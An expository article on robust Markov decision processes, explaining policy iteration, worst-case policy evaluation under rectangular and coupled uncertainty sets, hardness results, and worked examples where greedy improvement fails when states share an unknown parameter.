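# Optimising a policy against its worst case, and why greedy improvement can fail

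## Greedy policy improvement and the worst-case objective

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a decision maker who acts repeatedly in a world that responds partly at random. Operations researchers took it up in the late 1940s and 1950s, often to manage inventories, and it is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. The classical theory assumes that the decision maker knows the probabilities, but in practice someone has to estimate them. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point to repeated findings that errors in the estimates can make the policies computed from them much worse. Robust Markov decision processes, which date back at least to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, address this problem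 by seeking the policy that does best under the worst probabilities the evidence allows.

The classical problem can be solved simply, by starting with any policy, improving it in each state separately, and repeating. Whether this method also works for the worst-case objective depends on why it works for the classical one.

### States, actions and returns

The model has finite sets of states and actions. When the decision maker takes action a in state s, the process moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and gives a reward r(s, a, s′). Together, these probabilities form the transition model, P. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ.

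A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if it may use everything seen so far. The return R(π, P) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given distribution over starting states. The value function v breaks this number up, listing the return from each state taken as the start, so that the return is just the average of v under the starting distribution. For a stationary policy the values satisfy one linear equation per state:

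v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Grand-Clément (2026) uses a small example throughout his lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It has a starting state S, a good state G and a bad state B. The process always returns to S from G or B. Leaving G gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The only real decision is in S, where action 1 leads to G with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, and action 2 swaps these probabilities.

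Let p = 3/4 and γ = 1/2. If the policy always takes action 2, the values satisfy v(G) = 1 + ½v(S), v(B) = ½v(S) and v(S) = ½[¼v(G) + ¾v(B)], so v(S) = 1/6, v(G) = 13/12 and v(B) = 1/12. If it always takes action 1, v(S) = 1/2, v(G) = 5/4 and v(B) = 1/4.

We can also compute this return from the policy's occupancy measure, which is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action under a given model. A policy that starts from S and always takes action 1 makes 4/3 discounted visits to S, 1/2 to G and 1/6 to B. Only G gives a reward, which is 1, so the return is 1/2.

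### Policy iteration for a known model

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard described in a 1960 book, alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it greedily. The evaluation step solves the linear equations for v. The greedy step then picks, in each state separately, the action with the largest expected value of immediate reward plus γ times v at the next state. The algorithm stops when the greedy step changes nothing.

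If the algorithm starts with action 2 in the example, the values of S, G and B are 1/6, 13/12 and 1/12. Taking action 1 once in S and then returning to the old policy is worth ½[¾ · 13/12 + ¼ · 1/12] = 5/12. This is more than 1/6, so the algorithm switches to action 1. The new values are 1/2, 5/4 and 1/4. Taking action 2 once would now be worth only 1/4, so the algorithm stops. The values of G and B also rose, even though the policy changed only in S, because both states lead back to S.

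Why is it safe to change many states at once? The greedy comparison in each state assumed that the old policy would take over after one step, and it won't. The answer takes a few lines. Let v be the value function of the old policy π, let π′ be the greedy policy, and write Tw for the values obtained by following π′ for one step and then collecting a terminal payment w(s′), discounted once. Since π′ does at least as well as π in every one-step comparison,

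Tv ≥ v in every state.

T is also monotone, meaning that raising the terminal payments never lowers the result, because T only averages them with non-negative weights. Applying T to both sides of Tv ≥ v therefore gives T(Tv) ≥ Tv ≥ v. Two steps of π′ followed by π are thus at least as good as one step followed by π, which is at least as good as π throughout. The same argument applies to any number of steps. After n steps the terminal payment has weight γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the limit is the value function of π′, and it is at least v in every state.

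Only finitely many deterministic stationary policies exist (those that always take the same action in the same state), and no round makes any state worse, so the process ends. Grand-Clément also proves a rate: each round shrinks the largest remaining gap to the optimal values by a factor of γ or better. At the end no action beats the current one in any state, which is to say that v satisfies the Bellman equation,

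v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

Following any other policy for one step and then collecting v earns at most v. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that following the policy for any number of steps before collecting v also earns at most v. This holds even for policies that depend on history, because under a known model, remembering the past does not change the probabilities of the next move. The final policy is therefore uniformly optimal, meaning that this single policy is optimal for every distribution over starting states.

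Uniform optimality is stronger than optimality from one particular start. A policy can be optimal from S and still choose a bad action in a state that it never reaches from S. This difference also matters when improving a policy. Grand-Clément gives an example with two decision states in which a policy earns nothing from the start and improves only if its actions in both states change. Someone looking only at the return from that start would see no reason to make the first change. Policy iteration finds both changes because it computes the value of every state, including values that do not yet affect the return.

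### The worst-case objective

Now let the model be uncertain. The uncertainty set U contains the transition models that the decision maker treats as possible, and the robust problem is

max over policies π of [ min over models P in U of R(π, P) ].

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of π. The formula is often read as a game in which the decision maker commits to a policy and an adversary who knows it chooses a best response, the model in U that gives the policy its lowest return. That model then stays fixed for the whole run. The adversary is a way to state what a guarantee requires, and using it does not assume that nature is hostile.

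Most uncertainty sets come from data. One estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and includes every model within some distance of the estimate, using a smaller distance where there are more observations. In the example, suppose someone has tried action 1 in S twenty times and reached G fifteen times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for p from about 0.45 to 1. A stationary policy that takes action 1 with probability x earns ⅔[xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)] from S. Always taking action 1 guarantees only 0.30, because the adversary sets p to 0.45. Tossing a fair coin guarantees 1/3, because p cancels out when x is one half. No other stationary policy does as well, because the adversary picks the lowest p if x is above one half and the highest if x is below it.

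With two hundred trials and the same success rate, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.65 to 0.85. Action 1 now guarantees 0.44, and the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. So the size of the set can affect which actions the policy takes, as well as the value it guarantees.

Uncertainty sets can also be built without counts. A team may have several simulators of the same plant and no good way to choose among them, so U is a short list of models. Or an engineer may know from a data sheet that the friction of a joint lies within a certain tolerance. Each value in that range gives a transition model, and the same value applies in every state in which the joint moves, which will matter later.

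If a set of models built from data contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, then the policy earns at least its worst-case return with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because the worst-case return is the minimum over the set, so the return under any model in the set is at least that high. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) built their robust method on this reasoning, using a confidence region computed from an observation history. The probability refers to the drawing of the data, and the guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the confidence region, above all that the listed states capture everything relevant and that the true probabilities do not change. With a list of simulators or a tolerance range, δ is only somebody's judgement of how likely the truth is to lie outside the set.

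A policy may well beat its worst-case return even when the set misses the true model, so a 95 per cent confidence region can deliver more than 95 per cent assurance, but with a lower promised return. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that this is why the usual regions, which come from general-purpose inequalities like Hoeffding's, lead to overly cautious policies. They instead choose the set's size and position by Bayesian inference, leaving the max-min problem unchanged, and report better solutions with the same guarantee.

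### Two meanings of "conservative"

In offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns its policy from a fixed dataset without further trials, "conservative" means much the same as "robust". Picking the policy with the highest estimated return is risky, because it may rank first only through an error in the estimate. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes the general remedy as pessimism, which means using a low estimate when the value of a decision is uncertain. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) computes a lower bound on the value of each policy and returns the policy with the highest bound. This is again a maximum over policies of a minimum, but the minimum is over value functions that roughly fit the data, not over transition models. Pessimism can often be restated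 in terms of models without difficulty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) expresses one classic form of it as a robust problem whose models agree with the data wherever there are data, and elsewhere allow even the lowest possible reward forever.

Conservative policy iteration is something else. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, were concerned with a single fixed model whose values the algorithm can only approximate. If the approximate values are off by as much as ε in some state, the greedy policy can be worse than its predecessor by up to 2γε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 already makes that bound useless, since it allows a loss of 1.98. Their remedy is to move only part of the way to the greedy policy π′:

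π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′, with α between 0 and 1.

A full step, α = 1, is sure to help only if π′ chooses a better action in every state. A small enough step helps if the actions of π′ are better on average over the states that π visits. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) explains that the method is called "conservative" because it mixes the policies cautiously. The name remains in use, for instance in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025). But the method has no uncertainty set or adversary, and a policy reached by small steps can have a terrible worst case.

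### What the improvement argument takes for granted

The proof that greedy improvement works used the same model P to evaluate the old policy, compare actions in each state, and evaluate the new policy. The most obvious way to apply greedy improvement to the robust problem is to find a worst model for the current policy and improve greedily against it. The proof still shows that the new policy does at least as well as the old one under that model. But the robust objective is the new policy's return under its own worst model, which may be a different one, and this return can be lower than the old policy's worst-case return.

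A more careful method would let the adversary respond within each one-step comparison, so that in every state the decision maker chooses the action probabilities with the best worst case. This causes no problem in the three-state example, because p affects only the transitions out of S. It is also sound for rectangular sets, in which the adversary chooses independently in each state. A joint's friction does not fit this description, because the same friction value applies in many states, and the value that does the most harm in one state may be harmless in another.

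## Evaluating a fixed policy: the adversary's best response

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy π the policy evaluation problem. It is a subproblem of the policy improvement problem, which searches over policies. When the model is known, evaluation only requires solving the linear equations for v. When the model is uncertain, the difficulty depends on the shape of U. For some shapes, evaluation takes only a little more work than with a known model, while for others no efficient algorithm is known.

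### The adversary's decision problem

Suppose U is s-rectangular. Each state s then has its own set Uₛ of possible transition probabilities out of s. Each member of Uₛ gives one distribution over next states for each action. The adversary picks one member from each Uₛ, and no pick restricts another. Grand-Clément shows that the adversary's problem is then itself an ordinary Markov decision process.

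This second process has the same states as the original, and the actions in state s are the members of Uₛ. If the adversary picks Pₛ, the process moves to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a), because π still draws the original action. The adversary's reward is minus the decision maker's expected reward. A deterministic stationary policy for the adversary picks one member of Uₛ in each state s, which amounts to picking one model in U. The value of that policy in every state is minus the value of π under that model, so the adversary finds the worst model for π by maximising its return.

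The Bellman equation from the previous section therefore applies. With w for the adversary's values, it reads

w(s) = max over Pₛ in Uₛ of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ −r(s, a, s′) + γ w(s′) ].

Substituting v = −w turns the maximum into a minimum and gives the worst-case Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

v(s) = min over Pₛ in Uₛ of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

Its only solution, v^π, gives the worst-case return of π from each starting state. The adversary faces an ordinary decision process, which has a policy that is optimal from every state, so a single model is worst for every starting distribution. Remembering the past does not help in such a process, so the adversary would gain nothing by changing the model from step to step. The guarantee for a stationary policy therefore still holds if the probabilities drift over time, as long as they stay inside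 U. Uₛ need not be convex. The adversary minimises a linear function in each state, so a short list of candidates gives the same minimum as all the mixtures of them.

Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess v⁰ and putting the current values into the right-hand side again and again. If two guesses differ by at most ε in every state, then for each fixed Pₛ the right-hand sides differ by at most γε, and so do their minima. The true solution v^π reproduces itself, so every sweep shrinks the error by a factor of γ or better:

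maxₛ |vᵗ(s) − v^π(s)| ≤ γᵗ maxₛ |v⁰(s) − v^π(s)|.

With γ = 0.99, reducing the error a hundredfold can take about 460 sweeps. The choices that attain the minimum in the last sweep also give an approximate worst model. If the computed values are within ε of v^π, the values of π under this model are within 2γε/(1 − γ) of v^π, or 198ε for γ = 0.99. A good estimate of the worst-case return can therefore come with a rather poor approximation of a worst model.

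The starting guess matters if someone wants to stop early. Suppose every v⁰(s) equals the lowest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. The first sweep cannot lower any value, and because the right-hand side is monotone in v, no later sweep can either. The values rise towards v^π from below, so each intermediate result is a valid guarantee.

The adversary can also use policy iteration, with a greedy step that picks the most harmful transition probabilities in each state. Greedy improvement works here because the policy is fixed and the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in others.

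### A sweep by hand

Grand-Clément's second example has two decision states, s₀ and s₁, and three absorbing states, s₂, s₃ and s₄, which the process never leaves. The absorbing states give rewards of ½, −1 and 1, respectively, at every step, and all other rewards are zero. In s₀, action 1 leads to s₁ with probability p and to s₂ with probability 1 − p. In s₁, action 1 leads to s₃ with probability p′ and to s₄ with probability 1 − p′. Action 2 swaps the two probabilities in both states.

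Let γ = ½, and suppose the data are consistent with any p from 0.4 to 0.8 and, independently, any p′ from 0.3 to 0.6. The policy to evaluate always takes action 1 in s₀ and takes action 1 with probability ¾ in s₁.

Starting from zero everywhere, the first sweep just collects one step of reward, so the values of s₀ to s₄ become 0, 0, ½, −1 and 1. Now for the second sweep. From s₁ the policy reaches the bad state s₃ with probability ¾p′ + ¼(1 − p′), which is 0.40 at p′ = 0.3 and 0.55 at p′ = 0.6. The two candidates for the value of s₁ are

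½[0.40 · (−1) + 0.60 · 1] = 0.10 and ½[0.55 · (−1) + 0.45 · 1] = −0.05,

and the adversary takes the second. From s₀ the candidates are ½[0.4 · 0 + 0.6 · ½] = 0.15 and ½[0.8 · 0 + 0.2 · ½] = 0.05, so it takes p = 0.8. Values between the endpoints need no check, because both expressions are linear in the unknown number.

| Sweep | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
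| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.055 | −0.075 | 0.875 | −1.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Limit | 0.06 | −0.10 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The largest error halves each time, matching the bound. The worst-case return from s₀ is 0.06. The same policy would return 0.215 if p and p′ were at the midpoints of their intervals, 0.6 and 0.45.

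The only extra computation compared with a known model is the minimisation in each state. For an interval, this means comparing two numbers. If Uₛ contains, for each action, all distributions within a given total absolute difference of an estimate, the adversary moves probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one until it reaches that limit. Grand-Clément lists other common distances for which this step is also efficient, including Euclidean distance and Kullback–Leibler divergence.

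### The same calculation in terms of visits

The return is also a sum of rewards weighted by the occupancy measure, and this gives a second way to evaluate a policy, which shows where the adversary does its damage. Suppose each Uₛ is a polytope, a set with flat sides and finitely many corners. A linear function attains its minimum over a polytope at a corner, so only the corners matter. For corner i of Uₛ, let rᵢ(s) be the expected reward of π for one step from s, and let Lᵢ(s′ | s) be the probability that π moves from s to s′. With ρ(s) for the probability of starting in s, the worst-case return is the optimal value of a linear program:

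maximise Σₛ ρ(s) v(s)
subject to v(s) ≤ rᵢ(s) + γ Σₛ′ Lᵢ(s′ | s) v(s′) for every state s and every corner i.

A vector v that satisfies these constraints is no higher than the right-hand side of the worst-case Bellman equation evaluated at v. Applying that right-hand side repeatedly gives a non-decreasing sequence that converges to v^π, so v ≤ v^π in every state. Each feasible v is therefore a lower bound on the policy's worst-case value, and the program finds the highest such bound.

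Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value and one variable for each constraint of the first. Here the dual is

minimise Σₛ,ᵢ m(s, i) rᵢ(s)
subject to Σᵢ m(s′, i) = ρ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ᵢ Lᵢ(s′ | s) m(s, i) for every s′, with all m(s, i) ≥ 0.

The constraints require the discounted visits to s′ to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into s′ from all states. So m(s, i) is the discounted number of visits to s on which the adversary uses corner i, and m is the occupancy measure of the adversary's decision process.

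In the example, a process that starts from s₀ makes 1 discounted visit to s₀ under the worst model, 0.4 to s₁, and 0.2, 0.22 and 0.18 to the three absorbing states. The return is 0.2 · ½ − 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.06, as before. All the weight in s₀ is on the corner p = 0.8, and all the weight in s₁ is on p′ = 0.6. A corner can have weight only if it attains the minimum in its state. If a state has no weight, the process never visits it under the worst model, so the adversary's choice there doesn't affect the return.

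The effect of uncertainty in a state also depends on how often the process visits it. Raising the upper limit of p by 0.01 changes the worst-case return by the product of the number of visits to s₀, γ, the difference in value between s₁ and s₂, and 0.01, which is 1 · ½ · (−1.1) · 0.01 = −0.0055. The same increase in the limit of p′ lowers the return by only 0.0040, even though the gap between s₃ and s₄ is almost four times as large, because the process visits s₁ less often and the policy's occasional use of action 2 offsets half of the change. If someone can run more trials in only one of the two states, and expects them to lower either limit by the same amount, s₀ is the better choice.

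All this assumes that the adversary can choose independently in each state. If one unknown number governed both s₀ and s₁, the adversary would have to mix the corners in the same proportions in both. Each proportion is m(s, i) divided by the total visits to s, so requiring the proportions to match would introduce products of variables, and the program would no longer be linear.

### Why evaluation is hard in general

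Evaluation can be NP-hard for sets that couple the states. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Joel Goh and co-authors, that starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem. This is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a network of points and one-way links has a closed tour that visits every point exactly once. The proof turns any such network into an evaluation problem whose answer shows whether the tour exists.

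Each of the network's n points becomes a state, and every state has the same single action, so only one policy is possible. The process starts in s₀ and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in s₀, including at the start, and 0 otherwise. The uncertainty set contains every doubly stochastic transition matrix (one whose rows and columns each sum to 1) that uses only the network's links. The column condition couples the states, because if one state sends more probability to a given state, the others together must send less.

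The adversary wants to keep the process away from s₀ for as long as possible. Let τ be the random number of steps until the process first returns to s₀. After each return everything begins again, so the return satisfies R = 1 + E[γ^τ] R, and hence

R = 1 / (1 − E[γ^τ]).

Under every model in the set, E[γ^τ] is at least γⁿ, so the return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). Under a doubly stochastic matrix, the process spends equal time, in the long run, in each state it can reach from s₀. There are at most n such states, so the average value of τ is at most n. Because γ^τ is a convex function of τ, E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^(E[τ]) ≥ γⁿ.

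If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can send the process round it. Then τ is always n, and the return equals the bound. Conversely, suppose some matrix attains the bound. Then τ must equal n every time, but the matrix might contain probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and so not describe a tour. By a theorem of Birkhoff, the matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, each of which sends every point along one link to a different point and so divides the points into one or more loops. If one of these matrices had a loop through s₀ with fewer than n points, the process would follow that loop with positive probability and get back to s₀ in fewer than n steps. So the loop through s₀ contains all n points, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle.

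With four points and γ = 0.9, for example, the worst-case return is 2.91 if a cycle through all four exists and higher if none does. If the adversary's best option is a loop of three, the worst-case return is 3.69.

The difficulty comes from having many unknown numbers that are coupled. The proof needs neither a complicated policy nor an irregular uncertainty set; its set is convex, has flat sides and takes only a few lines to describe. Some common cases are still easy. With a list of ten simulators, one evaluates the policy in each and takes the lowest result. With one unknown friction coefficient, a fine grid of values is usually enough. With dozens of coupled unknowns, exact evaluation becomes impractical and people use search or sampling instead. Any model that such a search finds has a return at least as high as the true worst case, so a search that misses the worst case overstates the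 guarantee.

### An exception: one budget for all states

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied coupled sets with a simpler shape. They start from an estimated model P̂ and allow every model whose distance from it is at most β, where one distance covers the whole table of transition probabilities. The adversary thus has a single budget to divide among all states and actions. They measure distance by an Lp norm: L1 adds up the absolute changes, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and so on. (The p in the name is the order of the norm, not a probability.)

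They first observe that the hardness proof by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem does not cover this case. That proof encodes an integer program in the uncertainty set, which needs one flat side for each constraint, whereas a ball imposes only one condition. Another hardness proof might still apply, so this alone does not show that the problem is easy. The positive result comes from the following derivation.

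Let b(s, a) be the part of the budget that the adversary spends on action a in state s. Once it has fixed these amounts, the choices for different states and actions are independent, so the remaining set is sa-rectangular. The whole ball is the union of infinitely many such sets, one for every way of dividing the budget. And in each of them the worst model has a simple form, as *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had already established. The adversary always wants to move probability from valuable next states to poor ones, and the values of the next states are the same wherever the process comes from. So it uses one direction u everywhere and varies only the amount:

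P(s′ | s, a) = P̂(s′ | s, a) − b(s, a) u(s′), where u sums to zero and has norm at most 1.

Such a change to a matrix is called a rank-one perturbation, and the Sherman–Morrison formula from linear algebra gives its exact effect on the return. If the rewards depend only on the state and action, the worst-case return is

R(π, P̂) − max over b and u of γ ⟨u, v⟩⟨d, b⟩ / (1 + γ⟨u, v_b⟩).

Angle brackets denote a sum of products. Here v and d are the value function and occupancy measure of π under P̂, and v_b is the value function π would have if the amounts b were the rewards. All three come from the estimated model, so evaluating each candidate doesn't require solving a new decision process. The factor ⟨d, b⟩ is large if the adversary allocates its budget to states the policy visits often, and ⟨u, v⟩ is large if the direction u takes probability away from valuable states. The denominator accounts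 for feedback. It shrinks if the change steers the process towards states where the adversary has allocated more of its budget, which gives the adversary more opportunities to do harm.

A problem with two states and one action illustrates this. The reward is 1 in state H and 0 in state L, and both starting states are equally likely. Under the estimated model, the next state is H or L with probability ½ each, and the discount factor γ is ½. The estimated return is 1. Splitting an L2 budget of 0.2 evenly between the states lowers the return by 0.1000. The perturbed process visits L more often, so the adversary can do slightly better by allocating 0.127 to H and 0.155 to L, which lowers the return by 0.1005. If each state had its own budget of 0.2, the return would fall by 0.141.

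The L1 norm is the easiest case because, for a fixed direction u, the penalty in the formula is a ratio of two linear functions of b, and such a ratio is largest at a corner of the set of allowed budgets. Under the L1 norm, every corner except b = 0 puts the entire budget on a single action in a single state, so it is enough to try each state and action and keep the worst result. In the small example with an L1 budget of 0.2, the penalty is 0.0526 if the adversary puts the entire budget on L, 0.0500 if it splits the budget evenly, and 0.0476 if it puts it all on H. The NeurIPS version of *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) accordingly claims a polynomial-time evaluation algorithm only for L1 sets.

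For the L2 norm, Kumar and colleagues find the penalty by bisection. They guess a penalty λ and test whether any b and u make the numerator larger than λ times the denominator. The true penalty is higher than λ exactly when such b and u exist, so each test halves the range. The test requires the largest value of ‖Ab‖₂, for a known matrix A, over all budgets b with no negative entries. This would be a routine eigenvalue calculation without the sign restriction, but with it, no efficient exact method is known for arbitrary matrices. They approximate the maximum by taking the eigenvectors of AᵀA, setting their negative entries to zero, rescaling them and keeping the most promising one. They prove that the resulting value of ‖Ab‖₂² is at least half the optimum.

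In their tests on random matrices, it did much better than that. At dimension 1,000 it found a value of 51.6 in 0.17 seconds. A general-purpose optimiser found 54.3 but took 314 seconds, and trying 10,000 random vectors gave only 33.9. They also evaluated random policies in randomly generated decision processes with eight actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 0.01. Given equal time, the bisection method found much larger penalties than random sampling did. The general-purpose optimiser, applied directly to b and u, did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at a poor solution.

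A 5 per cent shortfall in the inner step always biases the result in the same direction. If the approximation misses the largest value, the bisection stops at too small a penalty, and the reported worst-case return is too high. An overestimate undermines the guarantee the method is meant to give, and the tests on random problems do not show how large the error would be on a real one.

The derivation also assumes that β is small enough that every model in the ball has valid probabilities. If the estimated probability of any transition is zero, no positive β satisfies this assumption, because the ball then contains models in which that probability is negative. This is a serious restriction, because in most practical models each state leads to only a few others. The five-state example above violates this assumption.

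### When there are several worst models

Even when evaluation is easy, the worst model need not be unique, and different worst models can give the same policy different value functions. Grand-Clément shows this with the five-state example. Suppose p is known to be 0, p′ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the policy still always takes action 1 in s₀. Starting from s₀, the process goes straight to s₂ and never visits s₁. With γ = ½, the return is ½ for every p′, so every model in the set is a worst model. But the value of s₁ is (1 − 2p′)/2, which ranges from −½ to ½.

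If a program uses a solver to find a worst-case model, it will get one of these, depending on how the solver breaks ties. If it then improves the policy greedily against that model, it will choose action 1 in s₁ if p′ is below one half and action 2 if p′ is above, so the choice is arbitrary. Ordinary policy iteration depends on the values of states that the current policy does not visit, and here those values carry no information about the worst case.

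For rectangular sets, value iteration remedies this regardless of the starting distribution. It finds v^π, the solution of the worst-case Bellman equation, which is the lowest of all the worst-case value functions in every state at once. In the example, v^π assigns −½ to s₁. If the states share unknowns, there may be no value function that is lowest in every state. One can still compute the lowest value of each state separately, but the results may come from different models, and their average over the starting distribution is then only a lower bound on the worst-case return.

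## How greedy improvement fails when states share an unknown

In each state, the robust greedy step chooses the action probabilities with the best worst case in that state. If one unknown number affects two states, the worst case may be a high value in one state and a low value in the other, but the number can't be both high and low. A policy built state by state then guards against a combination that cannot occur. The greedy step can also miss a better policy that offsets a loss in one state with a gain in the other.

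### The shared-parameter example

Grand-Clément shows this with a variant of his five-state example. The transitions are the same as before, except that a single unknown p, anywhere from 0 to 1, now sets the transition probabilities in both decision states. From s₀, action 1 leads to s₁ with probability p and otherwise to s₂. From s₁, it leads to s₃ with probability p and otherwise to s₄. Action 2 works the same way, with 1 − p in place of p.

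The rewards are new. In s₀, action 1 earns 1 if the process moves to s₂ and nothing otherwise, and action 2 always costs 1. In s₁, action 1 earns nothing, while action 2 costs 1 if the process moves to s₃ and earns 1 if it moves to s₄. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts. The expected rewards are therefore:

| State | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 1 − p | −1 |
| s₁ | 0 | 2p − 1 |

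Let x and y be the probabilities of taking action 1 in s₀ and s₁. If the process always starts in s₁, the return is (1 − y)(2p − 1), which is lowest at p = 0, where it equals y − 1. The best policy therefore has y = 1 and guarantees 0. If the process always starts in s₀, the best policy has x = 1. The worst model is then p = 1, and the guarantee is again 0. The robust greedy step solves these two problems separately, so it returns x = y = 1.

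Now let the process start in s₀ or s₁ with probability ½ each. The return is

½[x(1 − p) − (1 − x)] + ½(1 − y)(2p − 1).

This is linear in p, so the adversary only needs to consider p = 0 and p = 1, and the worst-case return is

min{ x + y/2 − 1, (x − y)/2 }.

The greedy policy x = y = 1 guarantees min{½, 0} = 0. Raising x increases both terms, so the best policy has x = 1. The guarantee is then ½ min{y, 1 − y}, which is largest at y = ½. The best policy from the mixed start therefore tosses a fair coin in s₁ and guarantees ¼. No policy can guarantee more, because if p is ½, the best possible expected reward is ½ from s₀ and 0 from s₁, which averages ¼.

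The coin toss works as a hedge because a higher p lowers the reward in s₀, where action 1 earns 1 − p, but raises the reward for action 2 in s₁. With y = ½, the expected reward in s₁ is p − ½, so as p rises, the gain in s₁ equals the loss in s₀, and the average is ¼ for every p. The adversary would have to choose p = 1 to minimise the reward in s₀ and p = 0 to minimise it in s₁, but it cannot do both because the same p applies in both states.

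The greedy step cannot find this hedge because it evaluates s₁ on its own. In s₁, tossing a coin has a worst case of −½, while action 1 has a worst case of 0. The benefit of the coin toss lies entirely in s₀. Alternating best responses don't find the hedge either, because from the mixed start they switch between y = 1 and y = 0, each of which guarantees 0.

The size of the hedge depends on the probability q that the process starts in s₁. With x = 1, the same calculation gives the following results.

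| Probability q of starting in s₁ | Best y | Best guarantee | Guarantee of the greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| ¾ | ⅚ | ⅛ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the process rarely starts in s₁, it has to take action 2 every time it does, to make up for the risk in s₀. As starts in s₁ become more common, a smaller probability of action 2 is enough. The best policy in s₁ thus ranges from always taking action 2 to always taking action 1, although s₁ itself has not changed.

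The greedy policy is still better under some models. From the even start it earns ½(1 − p), which is more than ¼ whenever p is below one half. The hedge is better only when policies are judged by their worst case, as they are in the robust problem.

### No single policy for every start

For a known model, policy iteration ends with a uniformly optimal policy. In the shared-parameter example no such policy exists, because optimality requires y = 1 when starting in s₁ but y = ½ for the even start. Memory does not help, because the process has only one decision that matters and no history before it.

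Grand-Clément proves that this problem can arise with any closed, convex uncertainty set that couples the states (that is, any such set that is not s-rectangular), in a process with at least two states and two actions. For each such set, there is some choice of rewards and discount factor for which no policy is uniformly optimal, meaning best from every starting state.

The proof also uses a discount factor of 0. If the set is not s-rectangular, one can assign costs to the transitions so that no single model minimises the total in every state. In some state, the worst model for an even mix of starting states then differs from the worst model for that state alone. Grand-Clément chooses the rewards so that a uniformly optimal policy would have to use every action in that state. A policy that mixes actions can be optimal only if the actions are equally good under the relevant worst model. Here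 they would have to be equally good under both models, so the policy's action probabilities would have to be proportional to two lists of numbers that are not proportional to each other.

By the theorem, when the uncertainty set is not rectangular, some rewards leave no uniformly optimal policy, though a particular problem may still have one. These rewards may depend on the next state, as they do in the shared-parameter example. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, uniformly optimal policies exist for some non-rectangular sets.

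The failure can also occur with these simpler rewards, as a five-state instance from Grand-Clément and colleagues shows. From state A, either action leads to B with probability p and to C with probability 1 − p. From B, action 1 leads to D with probability p and to E with probability 1 − p, and action 2 swaps these probabilities. The process never leaves C, D or E, where the rewards at every step are ½, −1 and 1 respectively. The reward in A and B is 0, p can be anything from 0 to 1, and the discount factor is ¼.

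The only choice that matters is the probability β of taking action 1 in B. If the process starts in B, the return is

⅓(2β − 1)(1 − 2p).

With β = ½ this is 0 for every p. Any other β lets the adversary make it negative, so the best policy tosses a fair coin. If the process starts in A, the return is

⅙[1 − p + ½p(1 − 2p)(2β − 1)].

The coin toss now gives ⅙(1 − p), which the adversary reduces to 0 by setting p = 1. Always taking action 2 in B gives ⅙(1 − 3p/2 + p²), which has a minimum of 7/96, or about 0.073, at p = ¾. Grand-Clément and colleagues check the other values of β and find that none does as well.

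The reason is again that the adversary has to hedge, this time along a single path. C is safe and gives a steady reward, so when the process starts in A, the adversary wants to send it to B. That requires a high p, but a high p also means that action 2 in B probably leads to E, the best state. The adversary has to settle for p = ¾, which sends the process to B fairly often but lets it do fairly well there. If the process starts in B, the adversary doesn't need to get it there and can choose any p, so always taking action 2 would guarantee only −⅓.

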